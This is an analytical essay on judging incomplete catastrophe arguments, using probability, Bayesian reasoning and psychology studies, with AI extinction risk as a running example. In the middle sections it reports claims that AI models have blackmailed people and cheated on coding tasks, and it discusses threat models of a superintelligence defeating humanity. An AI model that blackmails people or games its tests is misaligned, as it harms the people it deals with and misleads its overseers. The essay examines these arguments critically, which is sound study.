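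If a second unfilled premise also has a range of 0.2 to 0.9, given everything before it, the conclusion's probability lies between about 0.016 and 0.32. The top of the range has barely moved, but it is now about twenty times the bottom, up from about five times. A related effect occurs even when every premise has a precise probability. *Degradation in Probability Logic* (Wallmann and Kleiter, 2014) explains that two such premises usually fix the conclusion's probability only to within an interval. It credits Gilio with showing that, in generalised versions of these arguments, the interval widens as premises are added.

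Stating the unfilled premise more exactly also changes the residual probability, r. Suppose the premise was "some process spreads the damage", with q at 0.5 and r at 0.05, so that the conclusion has a probability of about 0.19. The speaker then names one particular process, which has a probability of only 0.2. The product s × q falls from 0.15 to 0.06, but the other processes are as likely as before, and they now count as other routes to the conclusion. Nobody has learned anything new, so the conclusion should stay at 0.19, which requires r to rise from 0.05 to about 0.14. A critic who attacks the new premise and leaves r at 0.05 will underestimate the danger.

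## When does missing detail count against a conclusion?

Critics of a sketch argument often ask for missing details, such as which process would spread the damage. Naming a process makes the argument more specific, but not more probable unless there is new evidence. Whether a missing detail should lower confidence in the conclusion depends mostly on how hard people have looked for it and whether they would publish it if they found it.

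### Specifying and supporting

To specify a claim is to add detail that narrows it. "The town will flood in January, when the north wall breaks" is narrower than "the town will flood this winter", and the narrow claim can't be true unless the broad one is. For any claim A and extra detail B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

so specifying never raises a claim's probability, and it lowers it unless B was certain given A. To support a claim is to add evidence for it and leave the claim itself alone. If a surveyor finds a hole in the north wall, "the town will flood this winter" means just what it meant before, but it is now more probable.

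People often confuse two effects of adding detail, partly because the same detail can have both. A detailed story is less probable than the general claim it illustrates, but hearing it can be a reason to take the general claim more seriously. Suppose an engineer gives a 2% chance that some particle exists that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A physicist then describes one such particle and shows that it would break no known law. The engineer might give that particular particle only a 1% chance of existing, yet reasonably raise her credence that some such particle exists to 3%, because she has learned that the known laws of physics allow at least one.

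In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, builds up a sketch by answering one objection after another. In his scenario, a doomsday cultist asks an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to design a deadly virus and help release it. Nielsen offers the scenario to show how these arguments go and does not expect it to convince anyone.

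One objection is that nobody wants to end the world. Nielsen answers with the history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and whose leaders ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. This supports the premise "some group would try" because it gives readers a reason to believe it without narrowing it. Another objection is that the virus may be biologically impossible. Nielsen replies that each required trait exists in some known virus. This is weaker support because one virus would need all the traits, and he grants that nobody knows whether such a virus could exist.

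The best objection, in his view, is that institutions would stop the plot in some other way, such as by screening orders for genetic material. He answers that technology can advance too abruptly for institutions to adapt, and recalls an American admiral who was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. The admiral's mistake shows that experts can be badly surprised, but it is little evidence that every safeguard against this plot would fail, so the scenario's largest gap remains unfilled.

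Leaving out detail can make a conclusion more probable because a broad claim can be true in more ways. Suppose five kinds of accident could close a port next year, each with a 3% chance, and no two can happen in the same year. The forecast "a crane will collapse and close the port" has a 3% chance of being true, while "an accident will close the port" has a 15% chance. But the broader forecast is less useful to the port's manager, who can't tell from it whether to inspect the cranes or retrain the pilots.

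A broad claim can still be precise. A forecast that an accident will close the port this year covers many kinds of accident, but at the end of the year everyone can tell whether it came true. If the forecaster had predicted "serious trouble" instead, he could count a strike, a lawsuit or a bad quarter as a success. Vague wording also lets a conclusion seem probable on one meaning and important on another. "AI will do great harm" is quite probable if large-scale fraud counts as great harm, but people who hear it as a case for emergency measures are usually thinking of something much worse.

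### Failed attempts as evidence

Let K be the claim that somebody could complete the argument by filling in its missing premises. Let F be the fact that people have tried and failed. Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, gives the credence that K deserves after the failure:

P(K | F) = P(K) × P(F | K) / [P(K) × P(F | K) + P(not K) × P(F | not K)]

Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 50% in K. If completion is possible, a serious effort would succeed 60% of the time and fail 40% of the time. If it is impossible, the effort would still *seem* to succeed 5% of the time, because people make mistakes, and would fail the other 95%. Then

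P(K | F) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.2/0.675 ≈ 0.30

The failure lowers the reader's credence from 50% to about 30%. But suppose almost nobody has tried, so an apparent success had only a 5% chance if completion is possible and a 1% chance if it isn't. By the same calculation, the reader's credence falls only to 0.475/0.97, or about 49%, because failure was nearly certain either way.

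If a second serious effort, independent of the first, also fails, the credence falls from 30% to about 15%. But research teams are rarely independent. Three groups with the same training and assumptions may all miss the same answer, so their three failures count for little more than one. An argument's age is also a poor measure of effort, because a famous argument can circulate for decades without anyone competent working on its weakest premise.

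An apparent success in the first example would have raised the credence to about 92%. The present credence is the average of the two possible later credences, weighted by how likely each is: 0.325 × 0.92 + 0.675 × 0.30 ≈ 0.5. So anyone who would become more confident after a success must become at least slightly less confident after a failure.

These figures concern whether the argument can work, but its conclusion might be true even if it can't. Suppose the conclusion has a probability of 0.9 if completion is possible and 0.2 if it isn't, and that the failure affects the conclusion only through K. The conclusion's probability then falls from 0.55 to about 0.41. If the 0.2 were 0.8 instead, it would fall only from 0.85 to 0.83.

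For a long time, nobody could complete the argument for human-caused warming. Nielsen recounts that in the early twentieth century leading scientists such as Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about it because they believed different, very simplified models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus came in the 1980s and 1990s. A sceptic's complaint in 1920 that the argument was incomplete would have been fair but weak evidence against warming, because with the tools of the time the argument would have been incomplete whether or not the conclusion was true. One case picked in hindsight doesn't tell us how often incomplete arguments turn out to be right.

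### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

In the calculations above, everyone can see whether an effort succeeded. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well about extinction from superintelligence. People could use any of them to excuse vagueness, but they don't all justify the same gaps.

The most direct way to show that extinction is possible is to describe a convincing path to it, but that description could help somebody follow the path. Verified instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would persuade more readers than speculation that a superintelligence might invent one, but nobody should publish them. Nielsen therefore calls the vagueness of these arguments "something to celebrate and preserve".

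If people kept nine out of ten apparent successes secret, outsiders in the example of the serious effort would see a success 6% of the time if completion is possible and 0.5% of the time if it isn't. Seeing none would then lower their credence only from 50% to 49%. Secrecy therefore makes the absence of a visible success much weaker evidence against the argument, but it doesn't support the argument. When someone says that the details exist but are too dangerous to share, listeners have only that person's word for it.

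An expert's word can be strong evidence even when the expert withholds the details. Ted Taylor, whom Nielsen describes as the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a bomb-building method so simple that he preferred to keep it to himself. Taylor's career made the remark credible. His caution was also reasonable, because at least two people developed plausible designs after McPhee published the remark. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to get.

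The danger of publishing a detail excuses leaving it out only if the detail would help somebody do harm. Evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence, what it would want or how quickly governments would respond doesn't give anyone a weapon. Authors can also disclose dangerous details in private. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein went to President Roosevelt with detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and how this would lead to an explosion. A sceptic trusted by both sides could examine other claims privately and report only whether they hold up. Specialists disagree about how much to reveal. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects the views of 11 biosecurity experts, one of whom would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary.

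A strong enough warning can prevent what it predicts. If somebody around 1940 had published a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. This effect makes it hard to forecast what will happen, but it doesn't justify leaving steps out of an argument, because forecasters can state their assumptions.

An engineer might say that the chance of a flood is 30% if the town leaves its sea wall alone and 5% if it repairs the wall. If her warning makes a repair 80% likely, the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. A winter without a flood after the repair doesn't refute her 30% figure. A critic can still test that figure against towns that left similar walls alone. Nielsen also makes a conditional forecast in a footnote, where he puts superintelligence a few years to a few decades away if there are no major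 changes in attitude, wars or other disasters.

Nielsen wrote in 2023 that any path to extinction we can describe in detail doesn't, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. When he restated this in 2024, he added the words "to discover", which corrects an overstatement, because people can describe some paths that only a superintelligence could follow. For example, anyone can describe a plan to break into ten thousand computer networks within an hour, but no human could carry it out. An author who offers no example at all therefore needs a better reason than that nobody can think of such paths.

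Analysts can also make progress without knowing the path to catastrophe. Nielsen calls a cheap, simple method by which one person or a small group could cause a catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". He separates the question of whether any such recipe exists from the question of whether a superintelligence could find it. The first question is about physics and technology, and there is some evidence about it. For example, Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* features a form of ice that freezes any water it touches. If a simple seed of this kind were possible, it would probably have formed by chance and frozen the seas already, because water molecules in the oceans have fallen into so many arrangements. Nielsen finds this somewhat reassuring, but notes that it is little evidence about a seed that somebody might design and that is too complicated to arise by chance. He also grants that a superintelligence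 might fail to find a recipe that exists, though his intuition is that it would succeed.

### Can vagueness protect an argument from refutation?

Nielsen holds that these obstacles exist whether worries about superintelligence are well-founded or "total baloney". If he is right, we should expect much of the vagueness in either case, so by Bayes' rule it is weak evidence either way. Critics therefore can't treat the lack of a detailed scenario as strong evidence of safety, though that might be reasonable for meteor strikes, and worried people can't treat the obstacles as evidence of danger. Both sides need other evidence, and who must provide it is a separate dispute.

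But anyone with a bad argument can use the same excuses. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have alien goals and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone. The three critics run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer. They agree that demanding an example of a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. But they want a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and they say the book doesn't offer one.

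Yudkowsky and Soares list observations that they think their theory predicts, such as AI models resorting to blackmail or cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are human vices, so these observations better fit a theory of human-like motives.

An unfalsifiable theory can still be true. If it fits every possible observation as well as its rivals do, no observation can raise or lower its probability, so its supporters are left with their prior credence. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore most damaging to someone who claims to be nearly certain of the theory.

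Bayes' rule also constrains how each side can use the evidence. If a model's blackmail raises someone's credence in alien goals, good behaviour has to lower it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to appear friendly. That is a fair reason to lower the credence only slightly, but not to leave it unchanged. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. This counts against the theory only to the extent that, if the theory were true, AI systems of that period would have plotted and someone would have caught them.

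### Predicting a loss without predicting the moves

Sometimes people can predict an outcome without being able to name any of the steps that lead to it. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he doesn't know what moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would make against him, but he can predict that Kasparov would win, because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and expects him to be able to. If a friend drives him to the airport in a strange city, he can't predict the turns but expects to reach the airport. People who worry about superintelligence use the chess analogy when they are asked for a scenario. They argue that humanity would lose, even though nobody can say how.

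Such predictions are possible without any intelligence on the other side. A comment in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* points out that nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but that everyone expects about half of many tosses to be heads. Confidence of this kind needs evidence about the process as a whole, and in chess there is an enormous amount of it. Elo ratings summarise players' past results. A player who is D points behind an opponent can expect an average score per game, counting a draw as half, of

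1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates the chance of beating a player rated 2200 at 1 in 500, and of beating Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853, at 1 in 24,000. These estimates are crude because the rating gaps are so large, and titotal adds that the real odds against Carlsen would depend more on whether he was drunk.

This calculation doesn't require knowing Carlsen's moves, but it does rely on a record of games that began from the same position, under the same rules, between players who wanted to win. As a comment on *Belief in Intelligence* notes, predicting the result requires knowing that Kasparov is trying to win. A grandmaster teaching a child, for example, may lose on purpose.

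The starting position matters too. The chess program Stockfish 17 has a rating of 3640, according to *Just how good are modern chess computers*, so Carlsen could expect about 0.01 points per game against it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. At that rate, the game would be roughly even if Stockfish started about four pawns down. The rate is probably unreliable over such a large gap in ratings, but the example shows that a prediction from ratings can fail when one side starts with an advantage.

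We can know that a stronger player will win without knowing when one will arrive. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet AI researchers $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. *Chess and Informatics* records that he won the bet with a 4.5 to 1.5 victory over the program Chess 4.7, and that the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The researchers correctly predicted where computer chess was heading, but they expected it to get there too soon.

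Some predictions of harm have evidence as good as a chess rating. Suppose a company hires professional hackers to test its network, and they have broken into 40 of the last 42 firms with similar defences. The managers should expect them to get in, even though nobody knows which weakness they will use. The hackers' contract states their goal, their record shows their skill, and the earlier firms were in much the same position as this one.

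A superintelligence is more skilled than people by definition, so the analogy can assume greater skill once somebody builds one. But Barnett and colleagues dispute what its goal would be, and a stronger player is a threat only if it is playing against you. There is also no record of people competing with more capable machines for control of the world, and the two sides would start with different advantages. People would have the factories, power stations and armies, while the machine might have greater speed and many copies of itself.

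Readers of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* disagreed about how much intelligence would matter in a real-life struggle. One thought real life is so far beyond human ability that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive. Another replied that real life is chaotic, like the weather, so greater intelligence may help only on average over a long time and might not decide a single struggle. Chess does little to settle this disagreement, because both players can see the whole board and nothing on it happens by chance.

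## How do people misjudge arguments with added or missing detail?

Adding a cause to a forecast can't make the forecast more probable, but it often makes it seem more probable. People also tend to overlook causes left off a list. Psychologists have measured both errors in students and professionals, so a reader can roughly predict how catastrophe stories and lists of dangers will mislead people.

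### Forecasts with a cause added

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a survey of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Russians would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations.

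The first two rows of this table show the forecasters' average answers. The third row comes from students at the University of British Columbia. The averages are geometric means, which stop a few high answers from dominating.

| Event in 1983 | Estimate | Same event with a cause added | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
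| US oil consumption drops by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption drops by 30% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |

Any year with an invasion and a break in relations is also a year with a break, so the estimate of 0.47% can't be right unless 0.14% was far too low. Someone who judges a combination of claims more probable than one of its parts commits the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely a break would be *if* the Russians invaded than how likely the two events are together. The answer to that question is high, and it raises their estimate for the two together.

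The forecasters didn't necessarily contradict themselves, since different people answered the two questions. The mention of Poland may also have reminded one group of a way a break could happen that the other group had missed. That group would then have learned something from the scenario, as the engineer did when the physicist described a possible particle. We can't tell from the Istanbul results how much of the difference came from this reminder. Other experiments avoid the problem by showing both claims to the same person.

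The most famous example concerns Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. In case they had taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, other students rated "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still gave the feminist bank teller a higher rating.

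Expertise in the subject didn't help either. Tversky and Kahneman gave internists in the Boston area short case histories, such as one about a woman with a blood clot in her lung. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition, and partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Nearly all of them confirmed that they had not read a symptom listed alone as meaning the patient had no others.

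A motive can have the same effect as a cause. In another study, students read about John P., a meek businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the likelihood of several conclusions a police investigation might reach. 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the conclusion said he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The added words rule out revenge and self-defence, so they can only make the claim less probable. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it is a reasonable explanation, seems fairly likely, and isn't obvious until someone mentions it. Writers of catastrophe scenarios look for such motives when a reader asks why anyone would act as the scenario describes.

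### Does counting cases remove the error?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's results partly support him. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% wrongly gave a higher figure for the second group. Only 25% made the mistake when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when they also had to estimate first how many of the men were over 55.

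But asking people for counts doesn't always help. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other people estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the second-to-last letter, and their median was 4.7, although every word in the first group belongs to the second. The difference from the heart-attack study is that nobody saw both questions.

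People reading about a possible catastrophe usually see one scenario, without a broader claim to compare it with. Even if they write down the broader claim themselves, they can't easily imagine a hundred cases of an event that has never happened.

### Diagrams with branches missing

A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how people judge incomplete trees, using the example of a car that won't start. One group of experienced mechanics saw a full tree, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three branches.

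When a tree omits branches, the causes on them belong under "all other problems". Suppose, with invented figures, that mechanics with the full tree put 30 cars on the three branches that the shorter tree omits and 10 under "all other problems". Mechanics with the shorter tree should then put 40 under "all other problems". If they put only 15 there, they have overlooked most of the causes on the missing branches.

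Fischhoff and colleagues found that both college students and mechanics were "quite insensitive" to what the fault tree left out, even though the mechanics repaired the omitted systems for a living.

Adding detail under the trees' existing branches had only small effects, but a cause seemed more important when the researchers split it into two branches. So whoever draws a tree can make one danger look bigger than another without adding or removing any causes.

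Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the last branch. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which causes belong on which branch, or trust the diagram too much. How harshly to judge a reader depends on the explanation. It is reasonable to assume that an engineer's diagram includes the main causes, but it is a mistake to assume this of a diagram of something nobody understands well.

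Doctors make a similar error with diagnoses. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others did the same with a longer list that added three diagnoses, including appendicitis. On average, "none of the above" received 50% in the short list, while the same possibilities received 69% in the long list, where they were split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above".

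The missing share had gone to the diagnoses on the short list. Gastroenteritis received 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. An incomplete list can therefore make the dangers it names look about twice as likely as a fuller list would.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation for results like these. On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. A person judges a description H against an alternative A by how much support each seems to have:

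judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s(H) is the strength of the evidence for H that comes to mind. Listing the ways H could be true, which psychologists call "unpacking" H, usually increases s(H).

Suppose a port manager gives "an accident will close the port" a support of 3 and "no accident will close it" a support of 7, so she judges the probability of an accident to be 3/10, or 0.3. Someone then asks her about "a crane collapse, a fire, a collision or some other accident". If she gives these four possibilities supports of 1, 1, 1 and 2, the total is 5, and her judgment rises to 5/12, or about 0.42, even though she has learned nothing new about the port.

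Unpacking can work by reminding people of cases they had forgotten, but also by drawing attention to cases they already knew about. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. No doctor could have forgotten that patients may live for five years, so forgetting can't explain the excess.

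Support theory also predicts that the excess will disappear when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students in Toronto about the same patient. Half judged his chance of surviving the hospital stay, and half judged his chance of dying during it. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so people don't simply overestimate whatever they are asked about.

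Tversky and Koehler tested whether people overestimate a possibility because they take its mention as a hint that it is likely. They asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples with as many children as the last digit of that person's telephone number. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%, even though nobody could have taken a telephone number as a hint.

Unpacking can also affect decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students. All of them read that many diagnoses were possible, but half saw only sinusitis named, while the others saw sinusitis and four more serious conditions. In the first group, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second.

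The theory has exceptions. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found cases in which the judged probabilities of the parts added up to less than they should. Karmarkar (2022) notes that listing causes generally makes an outcome seem more likely, but cites Sloman and colleagues (2004), who found that listing atypical cases can lower the judged probability. For instance, a question about "death from a rare parasite, a tropical fever or any other disease" may lead people to think of obscure illnesses and forget about heart disease. Someone can therefore ridicule a danger by listing its silliest forms first, even when the list ends with "or any other".

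### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied how well people think they understand something, whereas the experiments above concern how likely people think an event is. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their 2002 procedure. Participants rated on a 7-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them work. Next they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

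People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. In *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

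This may be partly because people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. He wants to know which button to press, and a lecture on radio waves wouldn't help him. Anyone who can use the speaker may therefore feel that he knows how it works. Craver's filler terms can cause the same confusion in arguments, because a reader who knows what "the system escapes" would mean may feel that he also knows how it would happen.

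Researchers have also tried to use the illusion to moderate political opinions. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who had to explain how a policy would work rated their understanding of it lower and took less extreme positions on it. Crawford and Ruscio repeated the experiments in preregistered studies in 2021. Their participants also rated their understanding lower, but their positions did not become more moderate.

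The failed part of the replication suggests that asking someone to explain every step of their sketch argument may not weaken their belief in its conclusion, even if they discover that they understand the argument less well than they thought. That can be reasonable if they have other grounds for the conclusion, just as a driver who can't explain an engine still has good reason to expect the car to start.

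### What to expect from a scenario, a sketch and a list

Suppose three people warn a town about a new laboratory. The first tells a story in which a tired technician skips a check, a valve sticks, and a virus gets out through a ventilation duct. The second says only that "an accident could release something dangerous". The third lists four kinds of accident.

The townspeople will probably think the story more likely than it is, especially if each event seems to cause the next. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Townspeople convinced by the technician's story may therefore worry too little about the dozens of ordinary accidents that nobody would write up.

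Because the short sketch names no particular accident, readers should tend to underestimate the probability of a release. But readers who already agree with the sketch may also think they know how a release would happen, until somebody asks them to explain it. These errors won't reliably cancel out, because underestimating the chance of a release is a different mistake from overestimating how well one understands it.

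The accidents missing from the list are the laboratory's "all other problems". If the four named accidents are the whole argument, the residual probability is the probability of these unnamed accidents, which people will tend to underestimate. If the laboratory then proves that it has prevented all four named accidents, the town is likely to feel safer than it should.

A longer list would make people think of more dangers, but it could also make them overestimate the total. The Tel Aviv doctors' estimates were above the frequencies in the medical literature for all four outcomes. This is a reason to distrust long lists of routes to disaster, in addition to people's reluctance to give very low probabilities. In most of these experiments, though, nobody knew the right answer. When two groups gave different numbers for the same thing, at least one group had to be wrong, but the results didn't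 show which.

### From cars to catastrophes

Students made these mistakes, but so did forecasters, mechanics and doctors working in their own fields. Training in statistics helps in some conditions. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% committed the fallacy about Linda when they rated the two claims directly. But when the claims were part of a list of eight, 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science didn't notice that the rule they knew applied, and ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller.

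Expert risk analysis also differs from these experiments in ways that should reduce the errors. The participants answered short questions quickly, whereas a team of analysts may spend months on a fault tree, calculate with it and let critics search for missing branches. Tversky and Kahneman grant that breaking a question into parts and calculating gives some protection. They also chose their problems to bring out the fallacy, so their percentages don't measure how often people commit it in ordinary work.

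In other respects, the analyst of an unprecedented catastrophe is worse off than the mechanic. The mechanic underestimates "all other problems" even though he sees cars every week with faults he hadn't thought of. The analyst gets no such reminders, so it is reasonable to suspect that her error is at least as large. Nobody can measure it, because nobody knows how many ways the catastrophe could happen.

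There is less evidence about the illusion of explanatory depth in experts, although *Understanding, fast and shallow* says researchers have reported it in experts as well as novices. Keil (2012), in *Feasibility of Folk Science*, holds that everyone from small children to the most sophisticated adults relies on informal theories of how the world works. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists share the illusion in their own research. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests the illusion may grow as people come to feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

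Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that scientific explanations are always incomplete, so their gaps alone don't prove that scientists are deluded. He thinks scientists can find the limits of their understanding by registering their predictions in advance and writing their theories as formal models. An analyst can still write a sketch argument as a formal model when the catastrophe is too remote for registered predictions, and the model won't run until she has specified every step.

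None of these studies provides a correction factor. The Stanford doctors gave the same group of diagnoses 19 percentage points less probability when none was named than when three were, but that gap depended on which diagnoses the researchers left out. If they had left out only rare ones, the gap might have been close to zero. An analyst who adds 19 points to the "other" line of her own table is guessing, though she has good reason to suspect the line is too low.

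## How should one allow for the argument itself being wrong?

An analyst who has looked for missing branches and multiplied her probabilities carefully may still have made a mistake. Her final figure leaves out that chance because she calculated the figure assuming her argument was right. When the figure is very small, the chance of a mistake can matter more than anything in the calculation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and let A be the claim that the argument is sound. Then

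P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This formula is the one used for the flooded harbour town, applied to a whole risk assessment. A published assessment gives only the first factor, P(X | A). Readers have to supply the chance of a flaw, P(not A), and the residual probability, P(X | not A), themselves.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The case where the report is sound adds just under 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report had been flawed.

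The same reasoning applies to reports that a catastrophe is impossible, since they show only that P(X | A) is 0. It also applies to itself. Ord and colleagues suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that their own method is wrong and that readers should take the report's figure at face value. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

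### Faults of theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers to put into a model, from model uncertainty, which is doubt about which model to use. They can deal with both within an analysis by running several models over a range of values. But this doesn't allow for a mistake in the calculation, such as a misplaced minus sign, or for a false theory that all the models rely on.

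Ord and colleagues therefore ask three questions about an argument: whether its theories are adequate (T), whether its model is adequate (M), and whether its calculations are correct (C). The chance that it is sound is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The last factor has no condition because they assume that an arithmetic slip is equally likely whether or not the theory and model are adequate. For a forecast of an asteroid's path, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model consists of the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the Earth, plus a decision about which other bodies to include. The calculation uses the theory and model to produce a probability of impact. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's theory can be adequate even though it isn't exactly true.

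Each kind of fault has misled capable people. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because it left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

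No one has reliable figures for how often risk assessments contain calculation errors. Ord and colleagues start from the error rate in hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases even though lives depend on it. They suggest a lower rate for risk analysts, about one error per thousand simple calculations, because analysts have more time to check their work.

### The collider arguments

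The particle argument about a machine that might destroy the Earth resembles one that people took seriously. In 1999 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was nearly ready to smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would make a strangelet, a lump of hypothetical matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek called this "not plausible" in print, which led to more questions from the press, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). The laboratory's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

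*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" the proposed disasters. It also argued from observation. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, cause similar collisions throughout the universe, so any such disaster would have happened long ago, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) summarises the point. The Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, has survived about five billion years of bombardment.

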